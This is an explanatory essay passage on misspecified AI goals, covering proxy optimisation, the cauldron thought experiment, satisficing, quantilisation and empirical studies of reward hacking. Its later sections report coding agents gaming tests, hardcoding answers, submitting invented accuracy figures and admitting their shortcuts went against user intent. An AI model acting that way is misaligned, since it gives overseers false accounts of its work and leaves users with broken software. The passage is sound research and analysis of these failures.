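The same example shows where the theorem stops applying. If b could not fall below 4, the robot would finish with a = 6 and a true value of 3.18, close to the best possible. If the two goods were perfect substitutes, so that V = a + b, the true value would remain 10 however the robot divided the budget. A good that used none of the budget would fall outside the model, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute uses some of it.

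They also proved that two changes to the robot would help. If it can hold every ignored attribute constant while improving the proxy, each gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. A robot that had to leave b at 5 could raise a only to 5. But the robot would have to know which attributes to hold constant, and the original difficulty was that the designer couldn't list them.

Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy as the world changes. At a = 1 and b = 9, another unit of a is worth much more than another unit of b, so the person rewards a until it equals b. This guarantees improvement only if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot may waste resources, the best guaranteed outcome comes from switching it off immediately. Both versions require a robot that lets the person change its goal or switch it off.

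### Goals learned from data

Developers are now more likely to fit a model to many human judgements than to write an AI's goal as a short list of attributes. The people making those judgements mark down cruelty, waste and dishonesty without anyone having to list them, so a goal learned from enough such data might leave out very little. This is a serious objection to applying the theorem, which assumes that the proxy ignores at least one attribute completely. Learning a goal this way is also close to what Hibbard had in mind when he appealed to human consensus.

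The usual reply is that a learned function scores everything, including things unlike any of its training examples, and may well give one of those its highest score. Suppose people rate a drink with no sugar at 0, with one spoonful at 9 and with two at 16. The straight line that best fits these ratings is 8x + 0.33, where x is the number of spoonfuls, and it matches each rating to within 0.67. A maximiser that uses this line adds all the sugar the glass will hold. If that is 20 spoonfuls, the line predicts a rating of about 160. But if people's real taste is 10x − x², which fits all three ratings exactly, they would rate the drink at −200.

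A learner that tried curves as well as lines would have found 10x − x² from the same three ratings and stopped at five spoonfuls. The reply therefore shows that close agreement with the data is weak evidence about the maximum, unless the data include cases near it or the learner generalises as people do, but it does not show that a learned goal must fail. An AI that searches for the highest score will concentrate its search where the learned function's scores are too high.

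The learned goal may also fail even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines goals that give a little credit to something useful only as a step towards the real aim. Suppose the real aim is worth 100 points, but the agent needs a thousand steps to reach it again each time, so it averages about 0.1 points a step. If the learned goal gives 5 points for each step spent at a halfway stage, the agent does best by staying there forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* calls this misalignment severe, although the learned goal still gives far more points for reaching the real aim than for a step at the halfway stage.

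### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The law is too strong if taken literally, because people often benefit from optimising imperfect measures. Theorists have recently been trying to distinguish the harmless cases from the ruinous ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the error. They represent harder optimisation by considering only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m, and raising m. The outcome depends heavily on how common very large errors are. A distribution has light tails if extreme values are extremely rare, as with people's heights, and heavy tails if they occur occasionally, as with people's fortunes.

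When the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the proxy keeps raising the goal. This holds even though the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero among the top-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. For example, if the goal's variance is 4, the error's is 1 and the two are independent, the expected value of G is about four fifths of m, however high m goes.

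They contrast it with an example in which the goal has light tails, the error has heavy tails, and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good outcome. Under one choice of their parameters, the expected value of G at a threshold of m is about 1/m², which is 0.01 at a threshold of 10 and 0.0001 at 100, compared with an average of 1 before any optimisation.

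That collapse requires large errors to be linked to bad outcomes. Earlier work assumed that the error was independent of the goal, and found that with a heavy-tailed error and a light-tailed goal, further optimisation stops helping but doesn't drive the goal to its minimum. The smile example appears to have the harmful link, because the proxy overestimates human happiness most when the AI has turned everything into smileys, which is also when happiness is lowest. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results of this kind and suggests that the most important factor is whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. It acknowledges that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and that no one knows which family describes the errors in a learned human goal.

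Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell an AI to make its goal safe. They consider goals that score outcomes and stay fixed while a very capable agent pursues them, whether someone wrote the goals by hand or a model learned them. A robot with random controls falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes.

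They prove that a goal which avoids catastrophe must carry at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome, and D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because any particular safe outcome may prove impossible, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

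If picking out a safe outcome takes 1,000 bits, the threshold is 0.5 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 500 million bits (60 megabytes). Developers already train AIs on far more data. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers, perhaps terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes, but only as illustrations. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Neither theorem covers an AI that generalises as broadly as people do, so the objection from rich data still stands.

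The model also leaves out how developers use most systems today. They usually stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen. Such a system is not explicitly maximising anything, but Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation at which the AI does better than it would with no information. A designer would still have to find that level.

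## An AI told to fill a cauldron

Compression and smiles are goals without an end, since there is always more to compress and another face to make. An order that someone could finish in ten minutes looks safer but can still go wrong. Yudkowsky's usual example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot stop it. In the AI version, somebody tells an AI to fill a cauldron, expecting it to carry the four buckets needed and shut down, but it floods the workshop.

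Arbital discusses several repairs to this AI. They are the ones most people would think of, and they are simple enough that we can work out what the AI would compute after each one.

### More water, and a limit on moving it

In the most naive version, the utility function is the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron. Water that spills over the rim is still joined to the water inside, so it counts too. If each bucket adds one point, four buckets score 4 and 4,000 buckets score 4,000.

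A designer who has seen the flood might forbid the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material. Filling the cauldron with ten-litre buckets takes 40 kilograms, so the limit seems well chosen. The AI then uses its 50 kilograms to build a subagent, a small machine that fetches water and builds more machines like itself. The limit does not apply to these machines. If their number doubles every hour, there are 1,024 after ten hours, and the workshop floods again.

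This is the nearest unblocked strategy at work. If B is the set of forbidden plans, the AI's choice is

π* = argmax over π not in B of E[U | π].

The flood scored well because the score rises with the amount of water, and the ban removed only one way of delivering it. Suppose 1,000 different plans would flood the workshop, each scoring over 3,000, while the best plan the designer would welcome, carrying four buckets, scores 4. The AI will carry the four buckets only after the designer has forbidden all 1,000 plans, because any one left would score higher.

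Widening the ban doesn't help much. If the ban covers whatever the AI's machines move, the AI can pay a neighbour to run a hose. If it covers everything that moves as a result of the AI's actions, it forbids the job itself, because the owner, who weighs 70 kilograms, walks across the room to look at the full cauldron. Researchers studying low impact, which matters more for the order to paint cars, are looking for a general way to decide which effects to forbid.

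### A score that cannot go above 1

The weight limit did not fix the mistake of rewarding the AI for more water. A better designer would give the AI a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 if it does not, so that adding water beyond that would not raise the score.

The AI still cannot be certain that the cauldron is full. It may leak, somebody may tip it over, or the sensor may be wrong. With scores of 1 and 0, the expected utility of a plan is simply the probability that the cauldron ends up full:

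E[U | π] = 1 × P(full | π) + 0 × P(not full | π) = P(full | π).

Carrying four buckets might give a 0.999 probability that the cauldron is full. Building many machines that keep refilling it, in case one breaks down, might give 0.9999. The AI builds the machines because that probability is higher and its goal gives no weight to flooding the workshop.

Bounding the utility removes the reward for quantity, but a maximiser can take equally extreme measures to be more certain that it has met its goal, as in Bostrom's example of an AI told to make ten paperclips.

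The designer could also penalise water use. If the AI loses 0.001 points per bucket, four buckets score 0.999 − 0.004 = 0.995, and a flood of 4,000 buckets scores about −3. This prevents the flood, and a designer can add a similar penalty for any resource they can name. But suppose the AI can also reach a probability of 0.9999 by carrying four buckets and then locking everyone out of the workshop permanently, so that nobody can tip the cauldron over. That plan scores 0.9959, so the AI chooses it. The designer reduced the score for using water but not for blocking access to the workshop, which is another example of Russell's point about omitted variables.

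### Settling for good enough

An AI that pursues the last tenth of a per cent seems to lack a rule for when to stop. The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for aiming at an acceptable level instead of the best one, and Bostrom suggested building AIs that work this way. A satisficer might accept any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.999. Carrying four buckets meets that threshold, so the AI has no reason to search for a better plan.

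The flood also passes, at 0.9999. The definition of a satisficer does not determine which acceptable plan it carries out. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues explain that satisficing works well if the AI thinks of an easy plan before an extreme one. But an AI told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips might first think of making as many as physically possible, which is likely to pass any threshold. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

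The AI needs some way to decide which plans to consider first, and Arbital argues that a single stage that ranks plans may be enough to bring the flood back. Its example is a component that suggests plans and tries to save disk space. This component might suggest "keep pouring" first because it is a shorter plan than "pour, measure the level, and stop at the line". The satisficing stage, working as its designer intended, then checks the suggestion against the threshold and approves it.

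A satisficer may also build a maximiser. If a maximiser would fill the cauldron with probability 0.9999, handing it the job is an acceptable plan. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) says that a satisficer is not reflectively stable, meaning that it might approve of rewriting itself, or of building a successor, without its own restraint. MIRI's researchers could prove, with some caveats, that a satisficer can build another satisficer, but they could not show that it would have to.

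The threshold also needs care, because at 0.9998 the flood is the only plan in this example that passes, and the satisficer behaves just like a maximiser. A milder version of this problem appears in learning experiments. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and compares what it gets with a satisfaction level. If that level is too high, the agent's exploration never settles.

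Much technical work on satisficing agents has little to do with safety. In *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Gummadi (2024) have agents aim for good-enough behaviour because it takes less data to learn. They also report that their algorithm finds the optimal behaviour, where feasible, more efficiently than a comparable method, which is not an advantage for a designer trying to prevent a flood.

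One could add an upper limit to the threshold. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops agents that plan so that the expected value of what they achieve falls inside a target set. For the cauldron, the set might be probabilities between 0.990 and 0.995, which rules out the flood at 0.9999. However, an agent could flood the workshop with probability 0.993 and otherwise do nothing, for an expected value of about 0.993. The target range alone does not prevent this. The paper's agents also use performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies that meet the target, and preventing the flood would depend mostly on those criteria.

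### Mild optimisation

The designer wants all these repairs to produce what is called mild optimisation. Yudkowsky describes an AI that gets the job going well and then says "Okay done". He distinguishes this from low impact because a low-impact AI might try as hard as it can to shrink its side effects, and could go to extremes. A mild optimiser would also stop improving its impact score once that was good enough. Its restraint would have to survive reflection, so that it did not approve of building subagents that optimise harder.

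Engineers already use rough versions of mild optimisation. Taylor and colleagues mention early stopping, which halts a learning algorithm before it fits its training data too closely, and chess programs that search fewer moves ahead so that people can enjoy playing against them. Many AI systems are mild only because they lack the resources to optimise harder, and this mildness disappears as they improve. A general method would need a usable measure of how hard a system is optimising, which nobody had.

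### Quantilisation

The most precise proposal came from Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser chooses at random among good plans, but weights the choice by how ordinary each plan is. It works in four steps:

1. Take a base distribution γ, which gives every plan a probability. This could be the probability that a human helper would carry out the plan.
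2. Rank the plans by expected utility.
3. Starting from the top, keep plans until their probabilities under γ add up to q, a fraction the designer chooses.
4. Pick one of the plans kept, with probability proportional to γ.

At q = 1, the quantiliser imitates the base distribution γ. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that considers only plans with nonzero probability under γ. The cauldron example below uses q = 0.01, and γ describes the behaviour of a human helper who floods the workshop once in ten million attempts.

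| Plan | Probability under γ | Chance of a full cauldron | Probability under the quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build machines that flood the workshop | 0.0000001 | 0.9999 | 0.00001 |
| Carry four buckets, look for leaks, top up | 0.0099999 | 0.9995 | 0.99999 |
| Carry four buckets | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Carry four buckets in a hurry | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0 |

The top two plans together have a probability of exactly 0.01, so the quantiliser keeps those two. It floods the workshop once in 100,000 attempts, whereas a maximiser would flood it every time. It also does the job slightly better than the typical helper, because it checks for leaks.

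Taylor proved a general bound. Let c(a) be the harm done by plan a, measured by any function that is never negative. Then the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof takes two lines, where Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks a:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a, because the quantiliser keeps a share q of γ and scales it up to 1.

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a) = (1/q) E_γ[c].

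With q = 0.01 the factor is 100. If a flood does a million pounds of damage, the human helper causes an expected 10 pence of damage per job, and the quantiliser at most 10 pounds. The table shows the worst case, in which every flooding plan ranks near the top. If floods scored badly, the quantiliser would never choose a flooding plan.

The designer does not need to know what c is. The bound holds for floods, locked workshops and harms that nobody has thought of, provided actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause them. This is an advance on the weight limit, because a designer who writes a ban has to specify what it forbids.

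Taylor also showed that if all you know about the true cost is that the base policy keeps it low on average, you can't get more reward than a quantiliser does for the same limit on worst-case expected cost (*Explained simply quantilizers*). Guarding against every possible cost function means capping each plan's probability at γ(a)/q. You then get the most reward by giving the top-ranked plan as much probability as its cap allows and working down the ranking. *When to use quantilization* describes the result as a frontier, where each value of q gives the most reward available for one limit on worst-case expected cost.

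The bound also limits the subagent problem. A human helper would very rarely build a maximiser, even though doing so may be an excellent way to reach a threshold. If the helper would do it once in a billion jobs, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would do it at most once in ten million.

### Where the bound stops helping

Taylor and colleagues call the choice of base distribution the main problem, because a random plan from the distribution has to be safe and a random plan from its top 1 per cent has to be likely to succeed. The plans a sensible helper might use to carry buckets meet both conditions, but it is hard to see what the distribution should be for a task that no human has done.

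The two conditions conflict more as the task gets harder. A quantiliser multiplies every plan's probability by at most 1/q, so it also multiplies the chance of success by at most 1/q. If a human plan succeeds with probability s, a quantiliser needs a q no larger than about s to succeed reliably. If human plans cause disaster with probability d, the best upper bound on the quantiliser's chance of disaster is then about d/s.

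| Chance that a human plan succeeds, s | Largest q that allows reliable success | Guaranteed limit on disaster, if d is one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00000001 | None |

So the guarantee is most useful for jobs that people could have managed in a hundred tries. People who hope to use a very capable AI to cure a disease usually want something further beyond human reach. The proof would no longer show that a quantiliser is safe on such a task, though it might still be safe, since the bound is a worst case.

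Repeated use is another weakness. If an AI quantilises 100,000 separate jobs and the floods are independent, the expected number of floods is at most one, compared with 0.01 for the human helper, which is still a factor of 100. The factor can grow much larger when harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a dangerous machine has 50 ordinary parts, and at each step a human would pick the necessary part with probability 1/100. The human builds the machine by accident with probability 10^-100. If the necessary parts happen to rank highest, an AI that quantilises each step separately, with q = 0.01, could pick each of them with certainty and build the machine every time.

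Quantilising the whole sequence at once would restore the factor of 100 and keep the machine out of reach. But the AI would then do no better over its career than the best 1 per cent of human careers, which may be too little to justify building it.

MIRI notes that quantilisers also do badly when ordinary plans, the actions in γ, tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose ordinary plans do an expected 10 units of harm and 11 units of good, for a net gain of 1. The theorem allows a quantiliser with q = 0.01 to do an expected 1,000 units of harm and does not guarantee any increase in the good.

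### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models use a related method. They train the model to earn a high reward, but subtract a penalty when its behaviour moves away from that of a base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new policy π and a base policy β is

KL(π || β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)).

This is an average over everything the new policy does, whereas a quantiliser caps the increase for each plan separately. The difference can be large. With natural logarithms, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 never has a divergence above log 100, or about 4.6. An agent with the same allowance could spend it all on the flood, and flood the workshop 32 per cent of the time:

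0.32 × log(0.32/0.0000001) + 0.68 × log 0.68 ≈ 4.5.

A stricter allowance would lower that figure, but a deeper problem arises when the base policy is itself a learned imitation of people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examined an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Suppose one hypothesis is that the helper always carries buckets carefully. Another is that the helper does so until something unprecedented happens, such as snow in July, and from then on does whatever maximises the score. Both hypotheses fit the data equally well until it snows in July.

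The second hypothesis needs a program Δ bits longer, to describe the score, the new event, how high the agent is aiming and a short search procedure. The imitator therefore gives this hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the ordinary one. An agent can start maximising when the event occurs, and its total divergence from the imitator from then on is at most about Δ bits. If Δ were 1,000 and the agent had a million decisions left, the divergence would average at most about a thousandth of a bit per decision.

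More data hardly helps, because the amount of training does not appear in the bound. Longer training matters only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A quantiliser with a learned base distribution would have the same weakness. The real helper may flood the workshop once in ten million jobs, but an imitator that cannot rule out flooding might give it a probability of one in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the guarantee would then be at most one flood in a hundred jobs.

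The theorem is about an imitator that nobody could run. To see whether the argument matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for departing from the predictions of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. They found that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The result doesn't rule out that one of their premises, that nearly optimal policies are simple to describe, is false in practice. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet run the exact form of that either.

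*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) corrects the scores instead of restricting the search for high-scoring responses. RLHF trains a model on human feedback, usually with a reward model that predicts people's ratings. An ordinary reward model may overrate responses unlike those in its training data, and in the paper's experiments a language model trained on it did much better with the KL penalty than without. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic. With this version, the language model did better without the penalty, and the researchers found the pessimistic reward model robust against reward hacking.

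This is some evidence that a maximiser can be harmless if its score errs on the low side wherever it is unreliable. In the cauldron example, the AI would have to give flooding a low score because nobody had rated a flood. The evidence covers only the plans that the language models in those experiments could find.

### Language models with bounded targets

A language model predicts text, so it may seem unlikely to maximise anything endlessly. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models well behind the best systems of 2026. In one of their four text-based tasks, the model has to keep a level close to a target for 100 steps while random changes push it up or down. The task is similar to topping up a leaky cauldron without letting it overflow.

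The model earns 1 point for each unit it adds. There is no penalty when the level is within 10 units of the target, but outside that band the model loses 10 points per step for every unit of distance from the target. If the level is 15 units too high, the penalty is 150 points, and adding five more units earns 5. The model receives the points earned and the penalty as separate numbers at every step.

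Each model attempted each task ten times. The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began to overshoot, though some runs went well from start to finish. Some models kept increasing the amount they added. In a version with two levels to control, some controlled one and neglected the other.

These failures resemble the flood but have a different cause. The AI in Yudkowsky's example floods the workshop because that raises its score, whereas these models were losing points. Pihlakas and Kuriakose, who found the patterns mainly by reading logs, suggest that the models had begun to copy their own earlier actions regardless of the consequences. Their work undermines the assumption that a model will respect a bounded target just because it is stated clearly, though it does not support the claim that language models secretly maximise something.

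### Does edge instantiation resist patches?

Arbital offers patch resistance only as a hypothesis. The main reason it gives is that an advanced AI has many stages of thought, and any of them might rank plans and favour an extreme one.

The calculations for the cauldron are correct if we assume that the AI can build self-copying machines and that they make a full cauldron slightly more likely. They show that for such an AI, a weight limit, a bounded score or a threshold is not enough on its own. They can't show that every simple repair fails, because Yudkowsky chose which repairs to discuss. The argument from many stages is weaker still, because it shows only that some stage could favour the flood. A component that saves disk space might just as easily favour a short plan that does too little. Which kind of plan a real system would favour is an empirical question.

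Quantilisation is the best evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. For a single decision with a safe base distribution, it provably limits the damage from all extreme plans at once. Its weaknesses are in choosing the distribution and in long or difficult tasks, so it leaves open whether any method can keep a very capable AI mild while it does something people could not.

Arbital also concludes that knowing about edge instantiation would not help an AI project much, noting that MIRI knew about it and had no solution. But a small institute's failure to solve the problem in a few years is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed with the whole approach in comments under Yudkowsky's list of open problems. He preferred to treat most of these problems as ones an AI could learn to handle, since a person shown a plan with huge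 side effects would reject it and the AI could learn to predict that.

To get better evidence, Taylor and colleagues proposed building games similar to the Atari classics, with glitches that a clever player could exploit for points, and looking for methods that score well without exploiting them. A method that succeeded would still need testing on more capable players, because a weak player may not exploit a glitch only because it has not found it.

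## Coding agents graded by automated tests

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game with the kind of exploitable glitch that Taylor and colleagues wanted for their experiments. The researchers assumed that an agent rewarded for points would learn to race, but the game gives points for hitting targets and doesn't require a player to finish the course. According to an account from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the agent found a sheltered lagoon with three targets and circled there endlessly, smashing the targets while it crashed into other boats and caught fire.

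The lagoon was an unforeseen maximum because the researchers had pictured only better and worse ways of racing, and the agent found a way to score without racing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organisation that tests AI models, points out that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or what people wanted a player to do. Language models have much of this knowledge, so they are a better test of Bostrom's claim that a clever machine could know what its programmers meant and still do something else.

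### Passing the tests without doing the work

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run programs. Developers usually grade its work with tests, small programs that run the agent's code on chosen inputs and check the results. Suppose the job is to write a function that determines whether a number is prime, and the tests use 7, 8 and 11. A function that just stores those three answers passes, though it is useless for any other number. An agent might also pass by editing the tests or finding a file that contains the answers. In the earlier notation, the goal U is to pass the tests, and the designer's standard V is working software.

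Developers also use tests to train these agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, notes that developers can do this on a large scale because nobody has to judge the results. But if the model cheated in some of the high-scoring attempts, training reinforces cheating.

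A pass-or-fail test gives a capped score, like the one for the full cauldron. An honest solution and a cheat can both earn the maximum, but with different probabilities. Suppose a cheat would pass with probability 0.8. A maximiser does the work honestly on an easy task, where honest code passes with probability 0.95, and cheats on a hard one, where honest code passes with probability 0.3. Coding agents are not explicit maximisers, but training that rewards passes could push them towards the same pattern.

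### How often agents cheat

In 2025, METR reported on tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on two sets of programming and AI research tasks. The model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set, HCAST, and in about 30 per cent on the other, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR thinks it may have missed many cases. It had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions they used them.

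Cheating can be hard to identify, because an unusual solution may simply be clever. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by creating tasks that an agent could pass only by disobeying its instructions. They took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test for a prime-number function might require 7 not to be prime. They told the agents to follow the written instructions and leave the tests alone. The strictest wording told agents to stop and explain the fault if they found a faulty test.

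The researchers built 349 such tasks from large software projects and 103 from shorter programming problems. Each task came in two versions, one with a single wrong answer in the tests and one with two tests that contradicted each other. GPT-5, one of eight models they tried, cheated on 76 per cent of the large-project tasks with a single wrong answer and on 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the shorter problems with a single wrong answer.

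These figures come from tasks that agents could not complete honestly, which is unusual. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The rate of cheating ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One task was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 noticed a file that already listed them and copied the list in two steps. Thaman counts this as an exploit, though the instructions did not mention the file and a person in a hurry might well have used it too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated much more clearly when it was asked to train and evaluate a small model. It handed in invented accuracy figures and an empty file in place of the model.

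Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. The rate of cheating rose for all 13 models, from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to mean much alone, but a rise across all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance, and we would expect it from the probabilities above.

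Zhong and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result, with models cheating more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible because an honest attempt at an impossible task always fails, however easy the original was. A harder original therefore can't make honesty less attractive and can only make a cheat harder to find. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may need longer to understand a difficult task even when they intend to cheat.

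Later models still cheat, but at very different rates. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) covers 1,300 attempts at very long software jobs. GPT-5.5 submitted work containing an exploit in 26 per cent of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The automatic checks caught every exploit that the audit identified, so none earned a reward.

Ranking models by comparing these percentages across studies would be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, recommends that any report of reward hacking state what it counts as one case, whether the agent could see the tests, how many independent runs there were, who or what decided that a run was a cheat, and whether the behaviour continued once the loophole was closed. The studies above differ on most of these points, so comparisons within one study are much safer.

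### When cheating spoils the measurement

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

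| How METR scores a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

None of these rules gives the right answer. When the model cheats on a run, METR cannot tell from that run whether it could have done the job honestly, so scoring the run as a failure may understate its ability and scoring it as a success may overstate it. Leaving the run out avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It thought the model was not far beyond its rivals, judging by other benchmarks and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review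 did not change its conclusions.

Other measurements have the same problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes coding software. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a well-known set of programming tasks. The model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A developer who relied on the score alone would think the agent much better at programming than those runs show.

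### Missed options, extremes and admitted shortcuts

METR had tried out its tasks on people and AI agents to make them resistant to cheating, so the exploits that o3 found there were, like the lagoon, options that fairly careful designers had missed. They support the claim that a designer's list of options is usually shorter than the agent's. In *ImpossibleBench*, however, the researchers foresaw the cheating and built the tasks so that every pass would be a cheat, because they wanted to count it.

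Few of the cheats were also extreme solutions. In METR's best example of one that was, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It submitted one that returned an answer the scoring software had already computed, so the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast. A running time near zero is at the edge of the scale, much as the molecular smiley is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's invented figures were not extreme, because it chose numbers that looked ordinary. An agent gains nothing by going to an extreme when its score has a ceiling or the checker requires only a plausible report.

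We might therefore expect more cheating where the score has no ceiling. METR's results fit this, since it found more cheating on RE-Bench, where it could look for cheating by checking for abnormally high scores, than on HCAST, where scores stop at 1. But METR offers other explanations for the difference. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, the tasks may have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software. The comparison does not separate these causes. The models also cheated on pass-or-fail tests, so capping the score did not solve the problem here either.

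Unlike the boat, a coding agent can sometimes say that its shortcut is unwanted. After o3 planned its impossibly fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its cheating was what the user intended. So some of these cases may be misunderstandings, but the fast program does not look like one.

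METR's question may have been what first made o3 consider the user's intention. However, Rogero reproduces reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training, before they acted, and one passage ends "Let's hack." Thaman's finding that 72 per cent of exploits came with a written rationale is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of the rationales he quotes present the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. This suggests that the model had a reason for taking the shortcut, but not that it recognised the shortcut as unwanted.

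The admitted shortcuts count against the common hope that better understanding will solve the problem by itself. If ignorance were the only obstacle, a boat agent that knew what a race was might have raced. But o3 had information about what the user wanted and did something else. That fits Bostrom's claim, although o3's goal, if it has one, came from training and not from a programmer's written instructions. An AI that can accurately predict its user's judgement still needs something that makes it act on the prediction.

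### Clearer instructions and better tests

The simplest fix is to tell the agent not to cheat. METR tried this with o3 on one task, running each version of the prompt 20 times. According to the figures Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs both with the original prompt and with an added request not to cheat. The rate was 70 per cent when METR added "Please do not reward hack" and 95 per cent when it asked for methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. METR also tried telling o3 that its work would help researchers fighting Alzheimer's disease, and o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. METR concedes that the story was contrived and that o3 may have recognised it as false.

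Other changes worked much better.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| An option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
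| An option to stop and call for a person | o3 | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Tests and files that are harder to exploit | Average of 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% | Thaman |

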